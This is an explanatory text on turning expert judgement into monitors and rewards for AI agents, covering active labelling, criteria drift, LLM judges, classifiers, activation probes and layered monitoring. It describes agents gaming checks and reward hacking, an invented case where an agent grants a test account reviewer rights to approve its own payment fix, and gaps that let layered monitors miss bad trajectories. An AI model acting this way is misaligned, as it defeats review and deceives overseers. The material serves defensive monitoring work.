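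A team can also ask about a feature directly, such as whether opening the checking script first counts against an agent. The answer applies to every trajectory with that feature, and weak supervision can turn it into rough labels for thousands of them. Park and colleagues mention an earlier system, DUALIST, that asked people to label both documents and the words its model currently used as signs of each category. Asking about features can catch a spurious correlate early. If the monitor has started to rely on long summaries, the engineer can say that summary length doesn't matter before hundreds more labels reinforce the mistake.

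These answers are still self-reports, and those about a named feature deserve more trust than free-text reasons. Using a marked passage as a hint about where to look is safer than training the monitor to ignore everything else, because the engineer may have marked the step that was easiest to explain.

### Choosing pairs for a reward model

For a reward model, experts usually compare two outputs and say which is better. The standard way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score *r* and assumes that an expert prefers A to B with probability

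P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the probabilities for comparisons within that prompt. We therefore can't tell from such comparisons whether a good backup repair deserves a higher score than a mediocre login fix. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, found that also comparing outputs from different prompts made labelling significantly more efficient.

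Some pairs teach the reward model far more than others. Suppose it scores a repair by one feature, the number of independent tests the agent ran after its last change, and currently gives each test a weight of 1. In Shen and colleagues' approach, the information that a comparison provides about this weight is

p(1 − p) × d²

where *d* is the difference in the feature and *p* is the predicted chance that the expert prefers the repair with more tests. Here are three pairs the team could send to the engineer:

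| Tests in each repair | d | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The team should ask the engineer to compare the repair that has one test with the repair that has three. Uncertainty sampling would have picked the repairs with one test and two tests, because that pair's *p* is closest to 0.5, but those repairs are so alike that the team would learn little about the weight from the answer. The team would also learn little from comparing six tests with none, because the engineer will almost certainly prefer six.

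Pairs that involve a trade-off are better still. Suppose the reward model also gives a weight of 1 to each problem the agent disclosed, and one repair has two more tests while the other disclosed two more problems. The predicted probability is 0.5 even though the repairs differ a lot, and the information about the weight on tests, taken alone, is 0.25 × 4 = 1. However, the expert's answer shows how they trade tests against disclosure, so the team needs other pairs to learn each weight separately. With many features, Shen and colleagues choose a whole batch at once to maximise its combined information, which discourages redundant pairs. When they tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, two rules of this type did best.

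Another approach is to keep a range of plausible reward models and have experts make the comparison that should narrow the range most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) sets out this principle. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies it to robots and focuses each comparison on the features the designers most want to settle. A team could do this with agents by showing experts two repairs that are equally well tested but differ in what the agent disclosed.

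There is recent evidence that choosing cases carefully may not be worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With the same number of labels, active selection brought no consistent gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The paper suggests that modern models have already learned so much that any varied set of comparisons is enough to steer them. The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model. Some of its runs collapsed under random selection, so it lost about 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average, compared with almost none under active selection.

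Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picks the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. In the example above, that rule picks six tests against none. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that rule but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by how informative their labels would be. Other models also did the labelling, and they judged general helpfulness and harmlessness, where random pairs differ in many relevant ways. In a pool where only one pair in 1,000 involves a weakened check, random selection would rarely pick one of those pairs. Still, a team should run random selection alongside any other method and drop that method if it doesn't do better.

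### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that experts' standards often change as they label, whereas active learning assumes they stay fixed. The researchers watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's outputs and collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. In the standard task, a model had to list well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift.

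Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to rethink what a ban on hashtags meant. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way would hide the change in criteria from anyone who looked only at the labels.

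The sessions were short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because graders changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare graders to judges in court, whose standards are never completely fixed.

Drift is especially harmful in active learning. If the engineer becomes stricter halfway through, early and late labels will conflict on the same kind of trajectory. The monitor's predictions for that kind will become less certain, so uncertainty sampling will select more of those trajectories for labeling, even though the team needs to relabel the old ones.

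A change may come from the expert discovering what they meant, as seems to have happened in the hashtag case. The expert may also be lowering their standard to what the model can manage, which seems more likely in the proper-noun case. Similarly, an engineer who has read 50 trajectories in which the agent accepts the check's pass may stop objecting to it.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for this worry. Experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria for nutrition advice and maths teaching, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing an output. The criteria changed the second time, and the three groups' criteria became more alike because everyone was now describing features of the output. The researchers warn that criteria written by language models alone might be fitted to flawed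 responses. The experts had often written their criteria from the prompt, before any output could influence them.

Experts should write down their criteria before they see any outputs, and keep that version. They can then read 20 or so random cases, as one of Shankar's participants recommended, before any of their labels count. The cases should be random because active learning selects borderline ones, which are atypical and so a poor basis for a standard. When a criterion changes later, the team can ask someone who hasn't been reading the outputs whether the new version describes good work better or only fits this agent's outputs better.

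### What Attune and ValiAssist do about drift

Two tools from 2026 allow for criteria to change and are designed to make the changes visible. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Attune, which starts from comparisons instead of a rubric. A language model compares many pairs of records, such as student essays, and gives reasons for each choice. The tool merges the reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then writes out rules that summarise the scores. Experts can edit the criteria and rules, drag a record to a different score, and mark records with their own scores to track how closely the tool's scores match theirs.

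Because the criteria come from the whole collection, the expert's standard depends less on which cases come first. One participant said that without such criteria it is easy to be too harsh on the first few essays. Attune was also more accurate than an automatically optimised prompt in all 12 comparisons that Chopra and colleagues ran. For example, when both had one example per score on emergency triage, Attune matched clinicians' scores 63% of the time and the prompt matched them 46% of the time.

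But Attune can only find criteria on which the records differ. If every agent in the pool accepts the check's passing result, comparing their records won't produce a criterion about independent testing. The eight experts who tried the tool trusted its criteria quickly and rarely revisited them after a first inspection, and each scored only three to eight records of their own. For a monitor, the experts themselves would need to add whatever the records lacked.

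*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) infers rules from programming instructors' edits to feedback that a language model wrote for students. From each edit, the tool proposes a rule about when and how feedback should change, then shows which other pieces of feedback the rule would affect. It also compares each new rule with the accepted ones. For example, if an instructor has a rule to remove code examples and then replaces one with pseudocode, the tool flags the new rule as a refinement of the old one. The instructor must then choose which to keep, rather than changing standards without noticing.

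In a study with 16 instructors, the final feedback met 91% of the instructors' own criteria when they used ValiAssist and 57% when they used a version with plain-language criteria. When the researchers gave them faulty criteria to repair, the repaired criteria were right 77% of the time with ValiAssist and 32% with the plain-language version. Instructors using ValiAssist also revised their criteria about six times as often while applying them. But in a separate technical test, the tool's inferred rules correctly identified which feedback needed changing only 68% of the time, barely better than the 65% for plain-language descriptions. The 91% also measures agreement with each instructor's own criteria, so an instructor who had relaxed their criteria to suit the language model would have scored just as well.

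## Turning expert judgement into a working monitor

Once a team has interviews, inferred rules and labels, it still has to turn them into a program. It first has to decide how much of an agent's work the monitor will judge at a time. It then has to choose a form for the experts' knowledge, from a few lines of code to a classifier that reads the agent's internal activity.

### How much to judge at once

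A monitor can judge one message, one action (such as a single command), one step (the agent's reasoning, its action and the result) or a whole trajectory. Actions are a natural place to start because they cause the harm, but a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to a violation.

Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every change to its payment software, and an agent has to fix a rounding error there:

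| Step | What the agent does | Rule that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a fix and requests a review | Agents may propose changes |
| 2 | Creates an account for running automated tests | Agents may create test accounts |
| 3 | Gives the account reviewer rights so that it can post results | Test accounts may hold reviewer rights |
| 4 | Runs the tests from that account and uses it to approve the fix | Reviewers may approve changes |
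| 5 | Releases the fix | Approved changes may go live |
| 6 | Reports that the fix passed its tests and its review | Agents must report their work |

The agent has approved its own change without taking any action that a rule forbids. A monitor that reads only messages would find nothing wrong with the report. One that reads single actions would find an approval from an account that is allowed to approve changes. A monitor that reads steps might catch the problem if the agent's reasoning before step 4 mentions using the test account to get around the review, but the agent may not write that down. The violation only becomes clear when someone compares step 4 with step 2.

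Judging each step separately also multiplies false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of harmless 200-step trajectories (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If it wrongly flags one step in 100, that rises to 87%.

Reading whole trajectories avoids these problems but can be very expensive. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR, which investigated, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and over a million fragments of other files. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them. That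 may be reasonable after a serious incident, but no company could spend so much on routine repairs. Judging the finished trajectory would also be too late for the payment software, because the fix would already be live.

A sensible compromise is for the monitor to judge the trajectory so far whenever the next action would be hard to undo. In the example, it would run before step 5 and read a summary of the earlier steps. The experts should help decide what the summary contains, because leaving out who created the test account would hide the violation.

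These choices matter more as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI used such a model internally, it found new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access to the model.

The labels have to match whatever unit the team chooses. Copying a verdict on a whole trajectory to every step would mislabel most steps, which is another reason to ask experts to mark where the problem lies.

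### Why unusual behaviour is not enough

*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) explains why a monitor for AI systems doesn't work well if it avoids the need for experts by learning what an agent normally does and flagging anything else. Banks use this method to look for credit card fraud. A model of normal behaviour describes what an agent does, but a monitor has to check this against what the agent should do. For example, a system that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals may perform well in general and still break the protocol of the hospital that uses it, and nothing in the training data would show this.

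Onnes proposes that people write down their expectations as prescriptions and build them into a separate, readable system that checks the AI system's outputs while it runs. On this view, people decide in advance what counts as wrong, and the monitor only compares the AI system's behaviour with that decision.

Norms are one source of prescriptions, and Onnes divides a norm into what should be done and who must do it and when. The second part is easy to forget, but "Test your repair in a second way" is a good norm for an agent that fixes backups and makes no sense for one that summarises meetings. Onnes's paper offers a framework rather than a working monitor, and leaves open how to represent norms so that a program can apply them. The five forms below are different ways to do this.

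To compare the forms, we can follow one indicator from the repertory grid, "no independent test", through each of them. This indicator is present when, after its last change, the agent does nothing to confirm the result except run the check it was asked to satisfy.

### Coded rules

A programmer can turn the indicator into a short program. The program finds the last command that changed a file and lists the commands after it. It flags the trajectory if those commands include the check but no command from a list of approved tests, such as restoring a file or logging in.

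A coded rule costs almost nothing to run, takes milliseconds and always returns the same result for the same log. Anyone who disagrees with a flag can find the line that caused it. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports that such rules are still in commercial use.

Rules usually fail because they are too literal. A rule meant to check that an agent has tested its backup might flag an agent that used a script it wrote itself, because the script isn't on the approved list. The same rule might pass an agent that started to restore a file, got an error and ignored it. Programmers can patch each case, but the patches accumulate and begin to conflict.

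Coded rules work best when the log already contains the fact they need to check. The payment example needs only one rule: the author of a change must not have created the account that approves it. Once somebody had thought of this rule, it would catch the violation every time and take almost no compute to run.

### Noisy rules combined by weak supervision

Experts often have rules of thumb that are right more than half the time but too unreliable to use alone. Weak supervision combines many such rules into training labels. The best-known system is Snorkel, which Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built at Stanford University.

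Snorkel's users write labelling functions, small programs that read a case and either vote for a label or abstain. In one medical example, a function votes that a chemical causes a disease if the word "causes" appears between them and the chemical comes first. For "no independent test", one function could vote "bad" when the coded rule matches, another "good" when the agent restored a file after its last change, and a third "bad" when the final report cites only the check.

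Snorkel then estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree, without using any correct labels. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose three functions never abstain, make independent mistakes, and are each as accurate on good trajectories as on bad ones. Let *c* be twice a function's accuracy minus 1, so that *c* is 0 for a function that guesses. For any two functions,

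2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Say that function 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of trajectories, and that those two agree with each other on 52%. The three products are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. This gives c₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and function 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 60% of the time. (The calculation assumes that the functions do better than chance.)

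These accuracies change how the votes count. If function 1 votes "good" and the others vote "bad", a majority vote gives "bad". But if good and bad trajectories are equally common, the probability that this one is good is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

Finally, Snorkel trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilities. The classifier can learn to classify cases on which every function abstains. In the medical task, none of the 33 functions voted on a sentence that described muscle weakness "after magnesium administration", but the classifier correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

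The method can go badly wrong when the functions make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the first five are 100% accurate and the others 50%, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Snorkel therefore checks for correlated functions and corrects for them. A monitoring team could easily create this problem by basing five functions on the same complaint from one engineer.

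To test whether writing functions beats labelling by hand, Ratner and colleagues invited 15 biomedical researchers to a workshop. After a day of instruction and practice, including two and a half hours for writing functions, the participants' classifiers averaged 30.4 out of 100 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Classifiers trained on seven hours of hand labels averaged 20.9. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7.

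The study is weaker evidence about experts than it looks. The participants were experts in biomedicine, but the task was to find married couples in news articles. Crowd workers made the hand labels, spending about ten seconds on each. So people who can program may get more from a day of writing rules than from a day of crowd labelling, but a day of careful labelling by experts might have done better than either.

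Weak supervision made the most sense when no program could read a trajectory and apply a criterion written in English. Language models can now do this, so a team might use Snorkel's method mainly to combine verdicts from several models and a few coded rules. The warning about shared mistakes still applies, since models with similar training may well make the same errors.

### A rubric read by an LLM judge

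An LLM judge needs the least translation. The team can write the indicator almost as the engineer said it:

*After its last change, did the agent test the result in any way that does not depend on the check it was asked to satisfy? Quote the command and its output. If the task was not a repair, answer "not applicable".*

The judge can recognise a test that nobody listed in advance, such as a script the agent wrote for the purpose. Changing the policy means editing a paragraph. But the judge has to read the trajectory, which takes seconds or minutes and costs more as the trajectory gets longer. It may also accept the agent's unsupported claim to have tested something, which is why the question requires the command and its output. The rubric contains only what the experts could put into words.

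A good rubric can take a lot of work to build, as the failure taxonomy MAST shows. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams of AI agents often do little better than a single agent. Six expert annotators studied seven popular systems on over 200 tasks. They used grounded theory, in which researchers start without fixed categories, take notes on what they read, and keep comparing and grouping the notes until new cases add nothing. This was slow because the trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines.

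Three annotators separately labelled the same five trajectories to check that different readers understood the categories in the same way. They then discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and repeated the process with new trajectories. After three rounds, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.88. Outsiders would probably agree less, because these annotators had just spent hours negotiating the definitions. On systems and tasks not used to build the taxonomy, human annotators reached 0.79, which is still high.

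The result was a list of 14 failures in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The last group accounted for a little over a fifth of the failures and includes "incorrect verification", which would cover the backup repair.

Cemri and colleagues then turned the list into an LLM judge. They gave o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, a trajectory and the definitions, and asked which failures had occurred. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58 with the definitions alone and 0.77 when the prompt also included examples of the failures. The definitions came from many hours of argument, but they evidently left out something that the examples supplied. A team with a good rubric should still put some of its labelled cases in the prompt.

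Other researchers soon adopted MAST as a shared vocabulary. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses it to classify the failures of AI agents that investigate problems. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a monitor that watches teams of agents in real time. The paper places most of the failures it targets in MAST's first two groups and leaves methods aimed at verification to later work.

The categories don't fit every case. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied them to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. Two fitted well, but the third, in which the agents drifted towards a midpoint, did not clearly fit any category. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that MAST concentrates on faults in a system's design, such as ambiguous prompts, and proposes a separate account of silent failures to complement it.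 Any team that borrows a taxonomy should add an "other" category and read the cases placed in it.

Taxonomies that start from failures, like the nurses' remembered cases of sepsis, also don't show how often the same signs occur when nothing is wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, presents a newer taxonomy drawn only from trajectories with wrong answers, and states that this taxonomy doesn't capture problems in those with correct answers.

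A rubric can also serve as a reward in training, but an agent then learns to satisfy it, so a rubric that works for monitoring may not be safe to train on.

### Synthetic examples generated from written rules

A team can also use written rules to generate training examples. A language model writes cases that follow or break the rules, and the team trains a smaller or more specialised model to tell the two apart. Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers this way to stop Claude from giving out dangerous information, for instance about chemical weapons.

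Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. People write a "constitution" that lists restricted and permitted kinds of content. Buying restricted chemicals is on one list, and explaining school chemistry is on the other.
2. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions in each category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
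3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known tricks for getting past safeguards.
4. The team adds harmless material from contractors and trains two classifiers, one for what users send and one for what Claude writes.

After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as this estimate crosses a threshold.

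The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content. Without permitted examples such as school chemistry, a classifier could learn to flag any mention of chemicals. For the indicator "no independent test", the restricted list would describe repairs that the agent confirmed only with the original check. The permitted list would include repairs with a second test, tasks where no second test is possible, and cases where the user had asked the agent to fix the check itself. An interviewer could collect many of these exceptions by asking the engineer when the indicator would be a false alarm.

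In the later version that Sharma and colleagues tested, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. When the rules change, the team can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This takes longer than editing a rubric but needs no new expert labels.

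The main weakness of invented cases is that they differ from real ones. A language model asked to invent a dishonest repair will probably write an obvious one, which starts neatly and ends with clear evidence of wrongdoing. A classifier trained on these cases could learn to recognize that style and miss a real repair that went wrong in the middle of 200 routine steps.

### The nuclear classifier

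Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shows how experts' knowledge can be turned into a running monitor, and how much real conversations can differ from invented ones. The NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. Its specialists know which questions would help someone build a weapon, but much of that knowledge is secret. In Collins's terms, it is relational tacit knowledge, because the specialists could state it but aren't free to.

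The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of it. They used this experience to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

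Testing the classifier raised another secrecy problem, since Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations. The company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against the correct labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

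In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, from August 2025, at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful. Axios later corrected the story.

The published figures also suggest that most of the test prompts were harmful. If all the errors (3.8% of prompts) were missed harmful prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, then harmful prompts made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the test set. With a little over 300 prompts in total, only about 80 would have been harmless, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few per cent. Almost no one who talks to Claude is trying to build a nuclear weapon, so in real traffic even a small false-positive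 rate could produce far more false alarms than real detections.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, called hierarchical summarization, reviews many flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified these as harmless. A conversation about enrichment and warheads may look suspicious on its own, but several hundred similar ones in the same week suggest that people are reacting to the news.

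The fix changed the unit of judgement but not the indicators. This seems wise, because a rule exempting talk of current events would have given anyone with bad intentions an easy excuse. But the review only helps with false alarms, because a harmful conversation that the classifier misses never reaches the second tool.

In deployment, the classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude during routine tests. The red teamers didn't know the classifier was running, so this was a fairer test than one on prompts written for the classifier. However, their prompts may be more blatant than those of a patient spy.

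### Probes on a model's internal activity

All of the forms so far use what an agent reads, writes or does. A probe reads the agent's activations instead, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to each token. The usual kind is linear. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *p* is the estimated probability that the behaviour is present, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The network has already computed *h*, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications for each token. It can run all the time, on everything.

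To build a probe for "no independent test", the team would take trajectories the engineer has labelled, record the activations as the agent begins its final report, and fit *w* and *b* to the labels. The labels could also come from a constitution, since Sharma and colleagues point out that their synthetic data can train probes too.

This indicator doesn't suit a probe well, because it concerns something the agent didn't do, which the log already shows. Probes are more promising for the engineer's underlying worry that the agent was gaming the check. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. If the signal is reliable across models, probes could catch tricks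 that no expert has described yet.

A probe can do better when the model is, in effect, already working on the question the probe has to answer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations made probes much more accurate, especially when training examples were few or differed from the test cases. Teams that rely on experts will usually face one of these problems. However, the model has to process the extra prompt, so the probe saves less compute.

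Probe failures are hard to notice because a probe gives only a number, whereas a coded rule or an LLM judge can point to a line in the log. The probe may have learned to detect difficult tasks instead of dishonest solutions. A team also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its agent from someone else won't have, and has to retrain the probe when the model changes. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* cautions that finding a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove that it improves safety more than watching behaviour would.

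### Choosing and combining the forms

The five forms differ most in what they cost to run and how they go wrong:

| Form | What the team makes from the indicator | Cost and speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | A search of the log | Almost free, instant | Too literal |
| Weak supervision | Several rough rules and a classifier trained on their votes | Some programming, then usually cheap and fast | Rules that share a mistake |
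| LLM judge | A question in plain English | Highest per case, seconds to minutes | Believes the agent's account |
| Synthetic examples | Lists of restricted and permitted cases | Training, then moderate and fast | Real cases differ from invented ones |
| Probe | Labelled activations | Almost free to run, instant | Learns something that merely accompanies the behaviour |

A new project should probably start with an LLM judge. It needs no training data, its mistakes are easy to show to an expert, and the expert's corrections can be added directly to the rubric. The team can move a criterion into code if the log contains enough information to decide whether it is met. They can train a faster classifier or a probe once the definition has stopped changing, since each change would otherwise require retraining.

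Large AI companies now combine several forms of monitor, running those that need the least compute first. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all the layers of the network and classify a user's message together with the reply. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and classify only the user's message. Using the input alone allows the system to act before the model has written anything, but it can't show whether the model gave a harmful answer. Both systems are built to detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model.

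OpenAI applies the same idea to its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Human responders come next. The probes check every token the model produces. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

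An invented example shows the savings and the danger of layers. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day, 100 of them bad, and that an LLM judge costs $1 per trajectory. A probe flags 2,000 trajectories, including 95 of the bad ones. The judge reads those 2,000 and passes on 150, including 85 bad ones, which people then read:

| | Trajectories read | Bad ones among those flagged | Daily cost of the judge |
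|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100,000 | 95 | – |
| LLM judge | 2,000 | 85 | $2,000 |
| People | 150 | – | – |

Having the judge read every trajectory would cost $100,000 a day. But the later layers can't catch the five bad trajectories that the probe missed, because only flagged trajectories reach them. The first layer should therefore flag generously and let the later layers filter out false positives. The company should also send a few random trajectories straight to the judge to find out what the probe misses.

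None of these layers will reliably find a kind of misbehaviour that no one has thought to describe or label. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, suggests looking at how users respond. A reasoning model reads real conversations for signs that the AI system has done something wrong and works out what it was. A user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" has pointed out a failure without needing a category for it. This approach depends on the user noticing the failure, and the owner of the broken backup wouldn't notice until they needed it. To catch failures like that, an expert still has to read some trajectories that no monitor has flagged.

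## Using expert criteria as a reward in training

Training on a rubric can turn a judge's rare mistakes into frequent ones. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, an LLM judge scores each one, and the training software makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the judge accepts any restore command as an independent test of a backup repair, even if the restore failed, and one repair in 10,000 includes a failed restore. Used as a monitor, this judge would wrongly clear about one repair in 10,000. But in a training run with 20,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, about 32 of the 320,000 attempts would get credit for a failed restore. Training would then make such repairs more common, so more of them would get credit, and by the end the agent may routinely offer failed restores as tests.

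A model can also exploit whatever the experts left out of their criteria. A physician may not think to write that an answer should stick to the question, because most of the answers they have read did. Training that gives points for each relevant fact will then push the model to go beyond what was asked.

### The arithmetic of a rubric reward

The usual reward is the weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight:

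R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ⁺ wᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The lower sum, Σ⁺, includes only positive weights. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so it lowers the reward when the judge finds the fault.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen would help a sore back. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. A short answer gives this warning and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist what to take instead. A long answer explains both medicines, suggests heat and gentle exercise, lists signs of bleeding and recommends seeing a doctor, but it also says that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine.

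| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains what both medicines do | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests other ways to ease the pain | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Reward | | 0.40 | 0.70 |

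The unsafe answer scores higher even though the warning has the largest weight. Raising that weight above 12 would reverse the order, but somebody would have to raise it again whenever the rubric gained another criterion. A veto is more robust because an answer that fails the first criterion scores 0, whatever else it contains. The long answer then scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.40. To score higher, an answer must give the warning and add the useful details.

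*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) used vetoes to test 16 models on 223 tasks from professional work, such as assessing a takeover offer. An answer scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. These criteria describe mistakes that a senior practitioner would correct in a junior's first draft. The best model passed only 27.9% of the tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a plain weighted average would have given them a lot of credit.

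A milder approach gives no credit until an answer meets enough criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) set this threshold at 10 of 30 criteria for Chinese medical cases, because physicians' answers met about 10 on average. But this threshold treats all criteria as equally serious, so an answer with one dangerous mistake can still pass.

In training, it makes sense to have few vetoes and to use them where the judge is reliable. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each veto, a rubric with five vetoes gives zero to 23% of good answers (1 − 0.95⁵). And if every attempt at a prompt fails a veto, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows a similar principle, using program checks where possible and treating critical violations separately when it combines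 the scores.

### HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and about 48,000 criteria in all. The 262 physicians wrote the criteria and assigned each a weight. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two physicians. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so always giving the more common answer,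 "met", would have scored only about 0.44.

By this measure, an LLM judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. That is good enough for comparing models, but a reward has to meet a higher standard. Two physicians who disagree may err in different directions, but if a single judge makes the same mistake consistently, a model can learn to exploit it during training.

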